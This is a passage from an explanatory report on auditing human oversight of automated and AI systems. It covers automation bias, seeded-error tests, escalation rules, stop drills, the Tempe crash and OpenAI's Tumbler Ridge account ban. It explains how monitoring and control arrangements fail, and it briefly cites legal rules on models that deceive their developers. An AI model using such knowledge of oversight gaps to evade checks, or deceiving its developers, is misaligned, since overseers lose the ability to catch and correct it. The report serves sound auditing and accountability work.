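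Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They missed more real errors than the other participants but also rejected fewer correct figures, and Beck and colleagues found no change in accuracy after controlling for other factors. The extra step seems to have made participants more reluctant to mark figures as wrong, rather than worse at spotting errors. The invented agency may have the same problem if its caseworkers can confirm a suspension with one click but have to write a paragraph to overturn it. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, while offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference.

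Reviewers are also more likely to miss an error when the AI is only slightly wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, then had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which works out to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

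In the same test, experts who disagreed with a rating often left their own rating unchanged. An auditor should therefore record what a caseworker notices separately from what the caseworker does about it. If a caseworker writes "employer looks wrong" in the notes but confirms the suspension, the claimant still loses the money.

Benk and Miller examined how AI recommendations change how much evidence people require. Their 290 participants in Britain each made 20 judgments about whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present. Those who had only the exploration tools needed about as much evidence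 as people without AI.

At a benefits agency, the equivalent would be a caseworker who needs less evidence to stop a claimant's payment simply because a model has suggested it. An auditor who compared only accuracy before and after the model was introduced might miss this shift. Benk and Miller also report that expertise did not prevent it, but their participants were members of the public who differed in how well they knew this kind of puzzle, so the result may not hold for professionals. Decisions took longer with the exploration tools, at 48.5 seconds each compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

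### Does expertise protect against automation bias?

The evidence on professionals is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

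*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias gave domain experts a task that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found it recruited online workers, who had little stake in the task and were paid in a way that rewards speed. The survey attributes the bias to many participants having no incentive to check the AI properly. If so, results from online workers are a poor guide to what a trained caseworker does.

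But the radiologists had the relevant training, and many still followed bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Auditors therefore have reason to test the agency's own caseworkers on its own files rather than use a catch rate from a published experiment.

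To find out whether an AI recommendation misled a caseworker, an auditor needs to know what the caseworker thought before seeing it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, participants made an identification before receiving AI advice and could then change their answer. The researchers counted it as automation bias when someone switched to follow wrong advice. This method does not measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the AI raised no alarm.

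### Rare errors and suspected tests

A fifth of the files in the agency's test contained an error. In ordinary work the share might be 2%, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Reading a benefits file is different from searching a picture, so the effect may not be the same size.

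A shift in threshold could cause such a drop without any loss of skill. If errors became so rare that the invented agency's caseworkers overturned only 1% of correct recommendations instead of 5%, and their sensitivity stayed at 2.0, their catch rate would fall from 65% to about 38%. The test may therefore overstate the share of errors they catch in an ordinary week.

The auditor can reduce this distortion by planting errors in a smaller share of the files. If the share is 2%, the auditor needs 3,000 files to plant 60 errors, which takes 15 working days at the agency. Beck and colleagues found that people who began with three wrong figures did no better or worse afterwards than people who began with three correct ones, so a short run of errors may not change behaviour much. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, so the experiment is a weak guide to work where errors are rare.

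Reviewers who suspect a test may take more care than usual. Clinical laboratories have this problem because they know which samples are tests. Under US federal rules, a laboratory typically receives five test samples three times a year for each type of analysis, and must usually get at least 80% right. It must treat them like patients' samples. In the 1980s the US Centers for Disease Control instead had methadone clinics submit disguised samples to 13 drug-testing laboratories. In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone concluded from the results that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

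Five samples are also very few. A laboratory with only a 65% chance of getting each sample right would still score four or five out of five about 43% of the time. The programme is more informative over several rounds, and an agency that seeds a few files every month would likewise learn more from several months of results.

To find out whether the caseworkers suspected a test, the auditor can compare how they handled real files before and during it. If they spent twice as long on each file, or overturned far more of them, they probably noticed. The auditor can also ask them afterwards which files they thought were planted. If the agency seeds errors all year round, the extra care may become permanent. That would be good for claimants, but the catch rate would apply only while the seeding continued.

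### Review times and blind second reviews

Review times are easier to interpret when the auditor knows the right answers. If a caseworker confirmed an error the auditor had planted, after four minutes with the separate record open, she looked and missed it, so more time may not help.

Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones. They also averaged 55 seconds whether or not their answer was correct. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, though slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for other factors.

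Seeded errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A blind second review can find other kinds. The auditor gives a sample of finished cases to a second caseworker, who sees neither the first decision nor the model's recommendation. An expert then uses the original documents to settle any disagreement.

Suppose second reviewers at the invented agency look at 200 confirmed suspensions and disagree with 16, and the expert finds that nine of the 16 were wrongful. So at least nine of the 200 were wrongful. If the second reviewers catch only 65% of errors, the true number is about 14. It would be higher still if the first and second reviewers relied on the same faulty feed.

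Auditors need to hide the AI's recommendation from the reviewers whose answers they compare. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when the same AI suggestion has influenced them all. Reviewers can also agree often by chance when nearly every case gets the same answer. Two people who each confirmed 98% of files at random would agree on about 96% of them.

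### Can people do this job at all?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, first released in 2021, technology policy scholar Ben Green argues that people often cannot perform the oversight that government policies assign to them. They miss the algorithm's errors or override it when it is right. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto front-line staff. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

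*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations often buy AI systems because they expect them to outperform human experts, then ask those experts to catch the systems' mistakes. It adds that training and displays of the AI's confidence have helped inconsistently. In its summary of the hiring and lending experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

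The experiments partly support Green. Reviewers missed more than half of the planted errors in the teaching videos, and professionals failed to correct a biased hiring model. But people caught four in five garbled figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment, so whether reviewers can catch errors depends partly on the kind of error. A seeded test can show which kinds they catch. The invented agency's caseworkers are a reasonable safeguard against arithmetic mistakes but a poor one against false employer entries.

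The agency could give the reviewers a separate source for employment records and repeat the test with new files. If they then caught 16 of 20 false employer entries, the agency would have the kind of evidence that Green asks for. If they still caught only six, it should stop counting them as a safeguard against that error. It would then need another control, such as an automatic comparison of the two sources, or it could stop using the model for cases that depend on employment data.

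Part of Green's objection remains even if the caseworkers have a good catch rate. That rate doesn't show that the agency should be using the model, and managers might cite it to defend a model that causes more wrongful suspensions than its reviewers can prevent. The auditor could also have some caseworkers decide the same files without any recommendation, as Gaudeul and colleagues did with 460 of their participants. If that group made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers who used the model, the agency would have a strong reason to stop using it, however well the reviewers caught its errors.

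A test of reviewers also doesn't cover outputs that they never open. At Anthropic, according to Pistillo and colleagues, people review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that AI monitors flag each week (a later section covers how to test such arrangements). The invented agency's caseworkers open every file, but the auditor has to test the analyst who watches the totals for problems that show up only in aggregate. The auditor could replay the weeks around the feed change on a copy of the monitoring dashboard, with new dates, and count how many days of data the analyst needs before recognising the fault.

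## How do auditors check that a warning led to action?

A caseworker who spots a false employer entry protects one claimant. Her warning protects the others only if it reaches somebody who can suspend the model and that person acts on it. Auditors check this by tracing cases through the records. In a forward trace, they follow each flag in a sample to its outcome. In a backward trace, they start from known harm and search for earlier warnings about the same problem.

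### Tracing flags forward and harm backward

For the forward trace at the invented benefits agency, the auditor checks the year's list of 300 flags for gaps, then draws 60 at random. For each flag, the auditor looks for evidence that someone opened it, understood it, made a decision and carried it out. A ticket marked "resolved" is not enough, because staff can close a ticket without doing anything. If staff wrote on the ticket that the agency corrected a claimant's record, the auditor opens that record.

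| Outcome of the flag | Number |
|---|---|
| Staff found no problem and gave a reason the auditor could check | 31 |
| Staff confirmed a problem and fixed it | 14 |
| Staff closed the flag without giving a reason | 8 |
| A team leader escalated the flag and nobody made a decision | 5 |
| A manager ordered a correction that nobody carried out | 2 |

The audit trail is incomplete in 15 of the 60 cases, or 25% (95% interval about 16 to 37%). The auditor should also reinvestigate some of the 31 flags where staff found no problem, because staff can give a specific reason that is still wrong.

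For the backward trace, the auditor picks 40 successful appeals. For each one, the auditor searches the queue, emails, chat messages and complaint letters for any warning about the same fault raised before the claimant was suspended.

| Earliest warning about the same fault | Appeals |
|---|---|
| A message or letter that never entered the queue | 18 |
| None that the auditor can find | 12 |
| A flag that staff closed as a false alarm | 7 |
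| A flag that a team leader escalated and nobody decided on | 3 |

A forward trace would have missed the 18 warnings outside the queue, because the auditor drew its sample from the queue. It would also have missed the 12 cases without any warning, which are failures of detection.

A backward trace misses the warnings that staff handled well, because those claimants kept their payments and had nothing to appeal. It also misses warnings that staff ignored without any harm following. The auditor therefore can't use it to estimate how often staff respond properly, and it can make an ignored warning look like stronger evidence of a problem than it was. If caseworkers reported strange employer records eight times in a year, and seven of the reports turned out to be harmless typing errors, a backward trace would find only the eighth.

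### Counting the flags nobody has opened

Some flags have no outcome because they are still waiting. Suppose the invented agency installs a more sensitive monitoring tool after its faulty data feed, and the number of flags rises from about six a week to 120. Its analysts can investigate 90 a week, so the backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 360 after 12 weeks. If the analysts take flags in order of arrival, a new flag then waits 360 / 90 = 4 weeks. A similar fault would cause another 200 wrongful suspensions in that time.

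The delay might not show in the agency's statistics. The analysts opened 1,080 flags in those 12 weeks after an average wait of only a week and a half, because they opened the early ones almost immediately. If they had taken the newest flags first, the average wait would have been close to zero while 360 older flags went unread. The auditor should therefore ask for the number and age of the unopened flags, as well as the time staff took to open the others.

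Raising capacity to 120 flags a week would stop the backlog growing, but a new flag would still wait three weeks. With capacity for 150, the agency would clear the backlog in 12 weeks. Without adding capacity, it could investigate urgent flags first. If 12 of each week's 120 flags were urgent, those would hardly wait, and the rest would wait about 4.6 weeks instead of the current four. This works only if staff can tell which flags are urgent before investigating them. The earliest sign of the faulty feed was a single complaint, which might not have seemed urgent.

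Managers under pressure may close old flags in bulk. Auditors would probably detect this with a forward trace, because many of the sampled flags would have the same closing time and no individual reason for closure.

### Judging a decision not to act

Seven of the appeals followed a flag that staff had closed as a false alarm. The auditor knows how those cases turned out, but the analysts who closed the flags did not. To judge the decisions fairly, the auditor rebuilds each file as it stood when the analyst closed the flag and compares the decision with the agency's rules on that date.

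Rules rarely settle every case, so the auditor can also ask for a blind second opinion. The auditor mixes the seven files with 21 others that staff closed without any later harm, then asks ten experienced analysts from elsewhere which ones they would have escalated. If eight of the ten would have escalated a file, the original decision is hard to defend. If only two would have, the analyst probably made a reasonable call that turned out badly. An even split suggests that the rule is unclear. The harmless files serve as a check, because analysts who would also have escalated most of those may simply be more cautious than the agency can be in practice.

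An auditor should also ask what the analyst could easily have found out. Closing a flag may look reasonable given what was in the file, but it may still have been careless if a five-minute call to the employer would have settled the question.

The possible harm from waiting and the delays from pausing the model also matter. If the evidence suggested a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would wrongly stop 50 payments before the next review, the expected harm from waiting was five wrongly stopped payments. Pausing the model for a day might have delayed 200 decisions. Managers have to say in advance how they weigh such harms against delays, or an analyst can be blamed for either choice.

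A decision can follow the rules and still show that a rule is bad. For example, managers may have obeyed a threshold that they had set too high. The auditor should report their compliance and the flaw in the rule as separate findings.

### Testing the authority to stop the system

A decision to act is useless if nobody can carry it out. The auditor has already compared the agency's list of people who may suspend the model with the permissions in the software, and now asks the analysts and managers, separately, who could stop the model at four o'clock on a Friday. If their answers differ, the written policy is not much help.

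The auditor then checks whether anyone has ever used the authority to stop the model. A year without a stop may mean that the model worked well or that nobody dared to intervene. To tell these apart, the auditor counts the days that met the agency's own criteria for stopping the model. If there were six such days and no stops, the authority is mostly a formality.

Staff can also be penalised for stopping a system. Suppose an analyst at the invented agency suspended the model over what proved to be a false alarm. Her team missed its monthly target for completed cases and lost a bonus, and her manager told her to check with him next time. She still has the formal authority to stop the model, but she will probably hesitate to use it again. The auditor can look for such consequences in appraisals, bonus records and emails from the following weeks, and can ask staff in private about times when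 they considered a stop but decided against it. The agency could make these penalties less likely by excluding days with a stop when it measures teams against their targets.

A drill shows how long a stop takes. The auditor sends a simulated alert to the analyst on duty and has the agency suspend a test copy of the model, so that no claimant is affected:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The alert arrives |
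| 14:20 | The analyst recognises a fault |
| 14:30 | She calls the head of operations, who is on leave |
| 15:40 | The deputy orders a stop, after checking that he is allowed to |
| 17:10 | The supplier's engineer suspends the test copy, having waited for a written order |

The analyst took 20 minutes to recognise the fault, and the agency took another 2 hours 50 minutes to stop the model. If the model makes ten wrongful suspensions in an eight-hour day, the whole delay would harm about four people. The agency should name a second decision-maker, but it would gain more from opening alerts promptly, since the alert in the 20-day timeline sat unread for seven days. A three-hour delay would be far too long for a system that can do irreversible damage in minutes.

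The drill should continue after the stop, because the agency still has 200 cases a day to decide and caseworkers may have forgotten how to decide them without recommendations. Some drills should use a false alarm, so that staff don't learn to stop the model whenever the auditor visits. Even in a realistic drill, staff don't risk missing a target or annoying a manager, so a fast stop does not prove that anyone would stop the real system.

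### The operator in the Tempe test car

A person with full authority to stop a system can still fail to stop it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined such a case in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was on board to intervene if necessary.

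The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 113 metres in that time. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber did not let the system brake in an emergency to reduce the force of a collision, and relied on the operator instead.

The operator was looking at her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her resulting failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It also faulted the company for failures including ineffective oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that can set in when people watch a reliable machine. It attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The safety magazine ISHN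 reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

Video from the car's inward-facing camera helped investigators establish where the operator was looking. A recording can prevent a crash only if somebody watches it in time and acts on it. An auditor of a similar test programme could choose 60 trips at random, watch the footage and note each time an operator used a phone. The auditor would then ask for evidence that supervisors had reviewed those trips and spoken to the operators. If the auditor saw phone use on ten trips and the supervisors had recorded none, the programme would have a problem with its supervisors as well as its operators.

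An auditor tracing backward from the crash might have found other warnings. Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, writes that Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one although some employees had warned against it. An auditor would look for a written record of those warnings, the name of the person who rejected them and the reason given. After the crash, Uber introduced a safety management system, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, and the NTSB recommended that federal regulators review companies' safety plans before allowing tests on public roads.

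### Would the escalation rules catch the right incidents?

Staff can follow an organisation's escalation rules and still miss an incident that the rules don't cover. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested for such gaps. The researchers wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on existing AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance. They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each point what evidence had been available at the time. They also varied the facts to see when the decision changed.

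Using the criteria resulted in five escalations, two lower-level alerts and three discarded incidents. The criteria worked reliably for severe incidents with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. They worked less well for near misses and for harms that build up from many small events.

Gomez and colleagues explain the failures with a three-layer model. The bottom layer is data, meaning what can be detected and who can detect it. The second is definitions, including what counts as an incident and how to score its severity. The third is triggers, the thresholds at which somebody must escalate, and it depends on the other two. At the invented agency, a trigger of ten wrongful suspensions a week would do nothing if the agency counted a suspension as wrongful only after a tribunal ruled it so, or if the complaints office never shared its letters.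 Lowering the trigger to five would not help in either case.

The study found four blind spots in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 as they stood in April 2026:

| Blind spot | Example from the laws | How another field deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for confirmed harm | Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage | Countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization |
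| Assessing each incident alone | SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related ones | EU financial firms must group computer incidents that share a root cause |
| Thresholds that are vague or very high | The AI Act covers breaches of fundamental-rights law without measurable indicators; SB 53 uses more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | EU financial firms use measures such as 10% of users affected or 24 hours of disruption |
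| Treating continuous harm as an event | Both laws assume an incident that somebody can isolate | Banks escalate when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance |

SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers is an exception to the first pattern.

The image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot, illustrates the second. At the peak, users were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might have scored as moderate harm, but the group judged the millions of images together to be severe or catastrophic. But the paper also says that the incident did not reach the severe level in any one category on a quantified scale, so the decision to escalate it seems to have depended partly on judgment. The group acknowledges that other assessors might have decided differently. Ten incidents are also too few to estimate how often real criteria fail.

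For continuous harm, the group proposes tolerance-based monitoring. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that required escalation whenever such harm existed would apply every week, and staff would soon ignore it. Under the proposal, companies would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and set limits that trigger escalation when the harm becomes more frequent or severe, or affects different people.

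The invented agency could use the same approach for successful appeals, which normally average four a week. Suppose a slow drift in the model raises the average to seven. A rule that triggers an investigation in any week with more than ten would catch this within four weeks about 34% of the time. A rule that triggers one when the total for four weeks exceeds 24 would catch it about 74% of the time, with a false alarm roughly once in three and a half years. (Both figures assume that appeals follow a Poisson distribution.)

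A tolerance can also make existing harm seem acceptable. If the agency had always wrongly suspended 20 people a week, a rule based only on increases would never trigger. The agency also needs an absolute limit, which the proposal allows. Gomez and colleagues warn that without shared definitions and enough data, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

### The ChatGPT account banned before Tumbler Ridge

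On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account, and that people had then reviewed whether it broke the company's usage policies and whether to refer it to law enforcement.

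An OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises the Journal's report, in which anonymous sources said that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI did not identify "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time. The company also told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*.

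People disagree about who made the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on lawsuits by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department, which set the standards for referrals, report to him. Neither side's claims have been tested. A decision log from June 2025 with names, times and reasons would help an auditor establish who made the decision.

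To judge the decision without hindsight, an auditor would need the conversations as reviewers saw them and the referral rules in force that month. The auditor could then mix the file with those of other accounts OpenAI had banned for violent content to see whether it stood out. Outsiders have not been able to do this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February and ordered the company to produce it in September, and OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company has also lost a bid to keep the shooter's chat logs secret, according to the Global News headline *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

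An auditor can already fault the containment, because the ban closed only one of the shooter's two accounts. OpenAI says it discovered the second only after her name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she continued to discuss violence with ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but it failed to detect her. An auditor whose forward trace ended with "account banned" would have counted this flag as a success, so auditors have to check whether the person stopped using the service, not just whether the account was closed.

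An organisation that loosens its referral criteria should apply them to recent cases it closed under the old ones, and an auditor can check whether it did. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the improved protocol, she wrote, the company would refer the June account. She gave no exact date for the change, and the protocol may have changed again after the shooting. But if the more flexible criteria were already in place before the attack and would have covered the account, a review of past bans might have led to a referral in time. Her letter does not mention such a review. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that the Canadian government later asked for one.

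It is much harder to say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. The police therefore had warnings too, and a full backward trace would have to include them and the health services as well as OpenAI.

The criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* would not have helped either. Gomez and colleagues included the case among their ten incidents but excluded it under their framework because they considered AI a possible means of detecting the danger rather than a cause of it. The families' lawsuits dispute that view. The result means only that the case needed no international response, and OpenAI may still have been wrong to keep it from the police. Still, a company that screened incidents mainly by whether its AI had caused harm could overlook a failure by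 its own reviewers.

### Reporting more users to the police

Besides changing its criteria, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded that he had not seen a detailed plan for doing so, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued in September, seeking damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

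Some critics object mainly to who was allowed to make the decision. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, describes a gap in the rules on what AI companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour, and mentions discussions about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. That would make the decision more independent, but more people would read private chats.

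Other critics worry about reporting too many people. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer threatening conversations to the police, many users were angry, as Al-Sibai reported. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that any such system will produce false positives. He pointed to parents who had been reported automatically for child abuse images after photographing their children in the bath. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that companies should be open about how they handle these cases rather than refer more of them to the police.

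The scale of the problem depends on how rare real attackers are. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot company reviews 10,000 flagged accounts a year, and five belong to people who will attack someone:

| Referral rule | Future attackers referred (of 5) | Other users referred (of 9,995) | Referrals for each attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 50 | 26 |
| Flexible | 4 | 500 | 126 |

Under the flexible rule, the police learn about two more attackers and 450 more people who would not have hurt anyone. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what the police do next, since a quiet conversation harms an innocent person much less than an armed search. Some users might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and so never see its advice to get help.

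An auditor can't choose between these rules for a company or a legislature, but can estimate both kinds of error so that others can choose. OpenAI hasn't yet published the figures needed for these estimates. It says it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), and there is no baseline for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. Auditors would need those reports to include how many accounts people reviewed, how many they decided not to refer, and how many referrals the police considered credible.

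## How do auditors check that the response was recorded and the fix worked?

After an organisation acts on a warning, an auditor must still check whether its records let an outsider reconstruct the response and whether the fix worked. Suppose the invented benefits agency suspends its faulty model on day 20, repairs the data feed and restarts the model two weeks later. Six months later, the auditor finds only one line in the case file, "Data issue identified and resolved", and cannot check whether this is true.

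### What a usable record contains

A usable record for the same case would have these entries:

| Entry | Example from the invented agency |
|---|---|
| Facts known at each time | Day 15: several claimants' files list an employer they never had; cause unknown |
| Decision and reasons | Day 20: suspend the model; extra checks by caseworkers rejected because their screens use the same feed |
| Who decided | The head of operations, by name, under the agency's stop policy |
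| People affected | Case numbers, and how staff searched for them |
| Redress | Date and amount of each repayment, plus costs such as late-rent charges |
| Cause | The new feed matches employment records by name instead of tax number |
| Fix | The software version, who changed it and when it went live |
| Test for closing the case | Written before the repair: the model handles all the affected files correctly and makes no new kind of error |
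| Evidence that the fix met the test | The files used, the results and the tester's name |

Staff should add to the first entry as they learn more, without overwriting anything. If someone replaces "cause unknown" with the eventual explanation, a reader will think that managers knew on day 15 what they learned on day 19. The agency also has to write the closing test before the repair, because otherwise it can choose a test that the repair already passes.

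Sidhu and colleagues say investigators need both technical and organisational context. Technical context includes how people used the system and any changes to its tasks or permissions. Organisational context includes design changes after launch, documented safeguards and the process for approving decisions. Incident files often contain more technical context because software records much of it automatically. At the invented agency, the logs would show when the feed changed, but someone would have to write down who approved the change and what risks they considered.

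An account written after the events can still be useful if it separates what people knew at the time from what they learned later. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, recalled software in December 2025 because its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The chronology in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) starts with an event on 22 September that the company "would subsequently" identify as the first known case. That wording shows that Waymo did not yet know the event's significance on that day.

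### Spotting records written afterwards

Auditors can catch the simplest cases of backdating by comparing the date on a note with the date the system first saved it. They can also look for information the writer could not have had on the note's date. If a note dated day 9 blames the supplier's feed, but nobody connected the complaints to the feed until day 15, someone probably wrote or edited the note later. If the note included a repair ticket number that the system issued on day 18, that would be even stronger evidence.

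The auditor can also check copies outside the writer's control, by searching a backup from day 12 for the day 9 note or looking in the inbox of the person who supposedly received it. Save times may also reveal a problem, for example if a manager saved 12 weekly review notes within 20 minutes on the Friday before the audit. An investigation file with no mistaken theories deserves a closer look too, because people investigating a real fault usually suspect the wrong thing first.

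A late note may still be honest, since staff dealing with an emergency may have no time to write until the evening. A late note is also better than none, so the agency should let staff add one as long as it gives both the time of the event and the time of writing.

To make tampering harder, the agency can use a log that accepts new entries but not edits. It can also compute a hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and send it to an outside body. If the auditor later recomputes the hash and it matches the outside body's copy, nobody has changed that day's log in the meantime, though the entries could still have been false when staff wrote them.

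### Promised, installed, effective, validated

"We have fixed it" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence at the invented agency | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managers promised a fix | A signed plan with an owner and a date | Nobody has started |
| Staff installed it | The live system runs the repaired version in every office | The repair doesn't cure the fault |
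| It is effective | Wrongful suspensions stop, and no new fault appears | The people who made the repair chose an easy test |
| Someone independent validated it | A tester with no part in the repair chose the cases and confirmed the result | A later change may undo the repair |

Organisations often report that a fix was installed as if that showed it worked, because installation is the easiest thing to count. The auditor should check installation on the live system, because a repair ticket may be marked "deployed" while one office is still running the old version.

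The person who tests a fix should be independent both of whoever made it and of any manager who wants it to pass. The agency's own analyst could test a feed that the supplier repaired, but she would be under pressure to pass it if her manager had promised ministers that the model would be running again by Monday. She should be able to keep the case open without that manager's approval.

### Rerunning the failure and looking for new ones

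The most direct test of a repair is to repeat the original failure. The auditor takes the 200 files in which the invented agency wrongly stopped a payment and runs them through the old version first. If the old version doesn't reproduce the errors, the test conditions differ from the original ones, and a good result from the new version would prove little. Suppose that the old version gets all 200 wrong and the repaired version gets 188 right. The other 12 turn out to involve claimants who changed their surname, which the repair did not cover. (OpenAI has replayed an incident with new monitors in place, as a later section describes.)

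The auditor should also test the repair on files with employers and spellings that were not in the original 200 cases, because a programmer who has seen those cases could write a repair that works only for those employers.

A repair can also break something that used to work. To check for this, the auditor runs 1,000 older files through the versions from before and after the repair, and reads only those where the recommendation changes. Suppose 15 change, and nine of the new recommendations are wrong. At 200 recommendations a day, that rate would add almost two errors a day. The repair would still be an improvement on ten wrongful suspensions a day, but it would need more work.

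The Waymo fault came from a software release in August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The company explained that its cars already had features to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on because their software classified them as blocking it.

Fixing the software does not help people it has already harmed. Suppose the invented agency repaid only the 120 claimants who complained or appealed. The auditor can find the other 80 claimants who were harmed by rerunning all 4,000 recommendations from the 20 days of the fault with correct employment records. The auditor then checks that the money reached them, since some may have moved or closed their bank accounts.

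Organisations can also underestimate how far a fault extends. In October 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into a group of recalls for loose hardware in vehicle batteries. Volvo Trucks' recall began with 13 vehicles in early 2025 and grew in steps to 174 by July. NHTSA noted that such expansions often followed failures in vehicles outside the original recall. At the invented agency, the equivalent would be another office that uses the same feed but nobody thought to check.

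### How many quiet months are enough?

Organisations often cite the absence of new incidents as evidence that a fix worked. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the fault occurred before the fix. If a fault occurs independently at an average rate of *r* times a month, the chance of it not occurring in *t* months is e^(−*rt*). A fault that occurred once a month on average would therefore have a 37% chance of not occurring in a given month even if nothing had been fixed.

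| Quiet months | Chance if the fix did nothing | Chance if the fix halved the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 2 | 14% | 37% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 5% |

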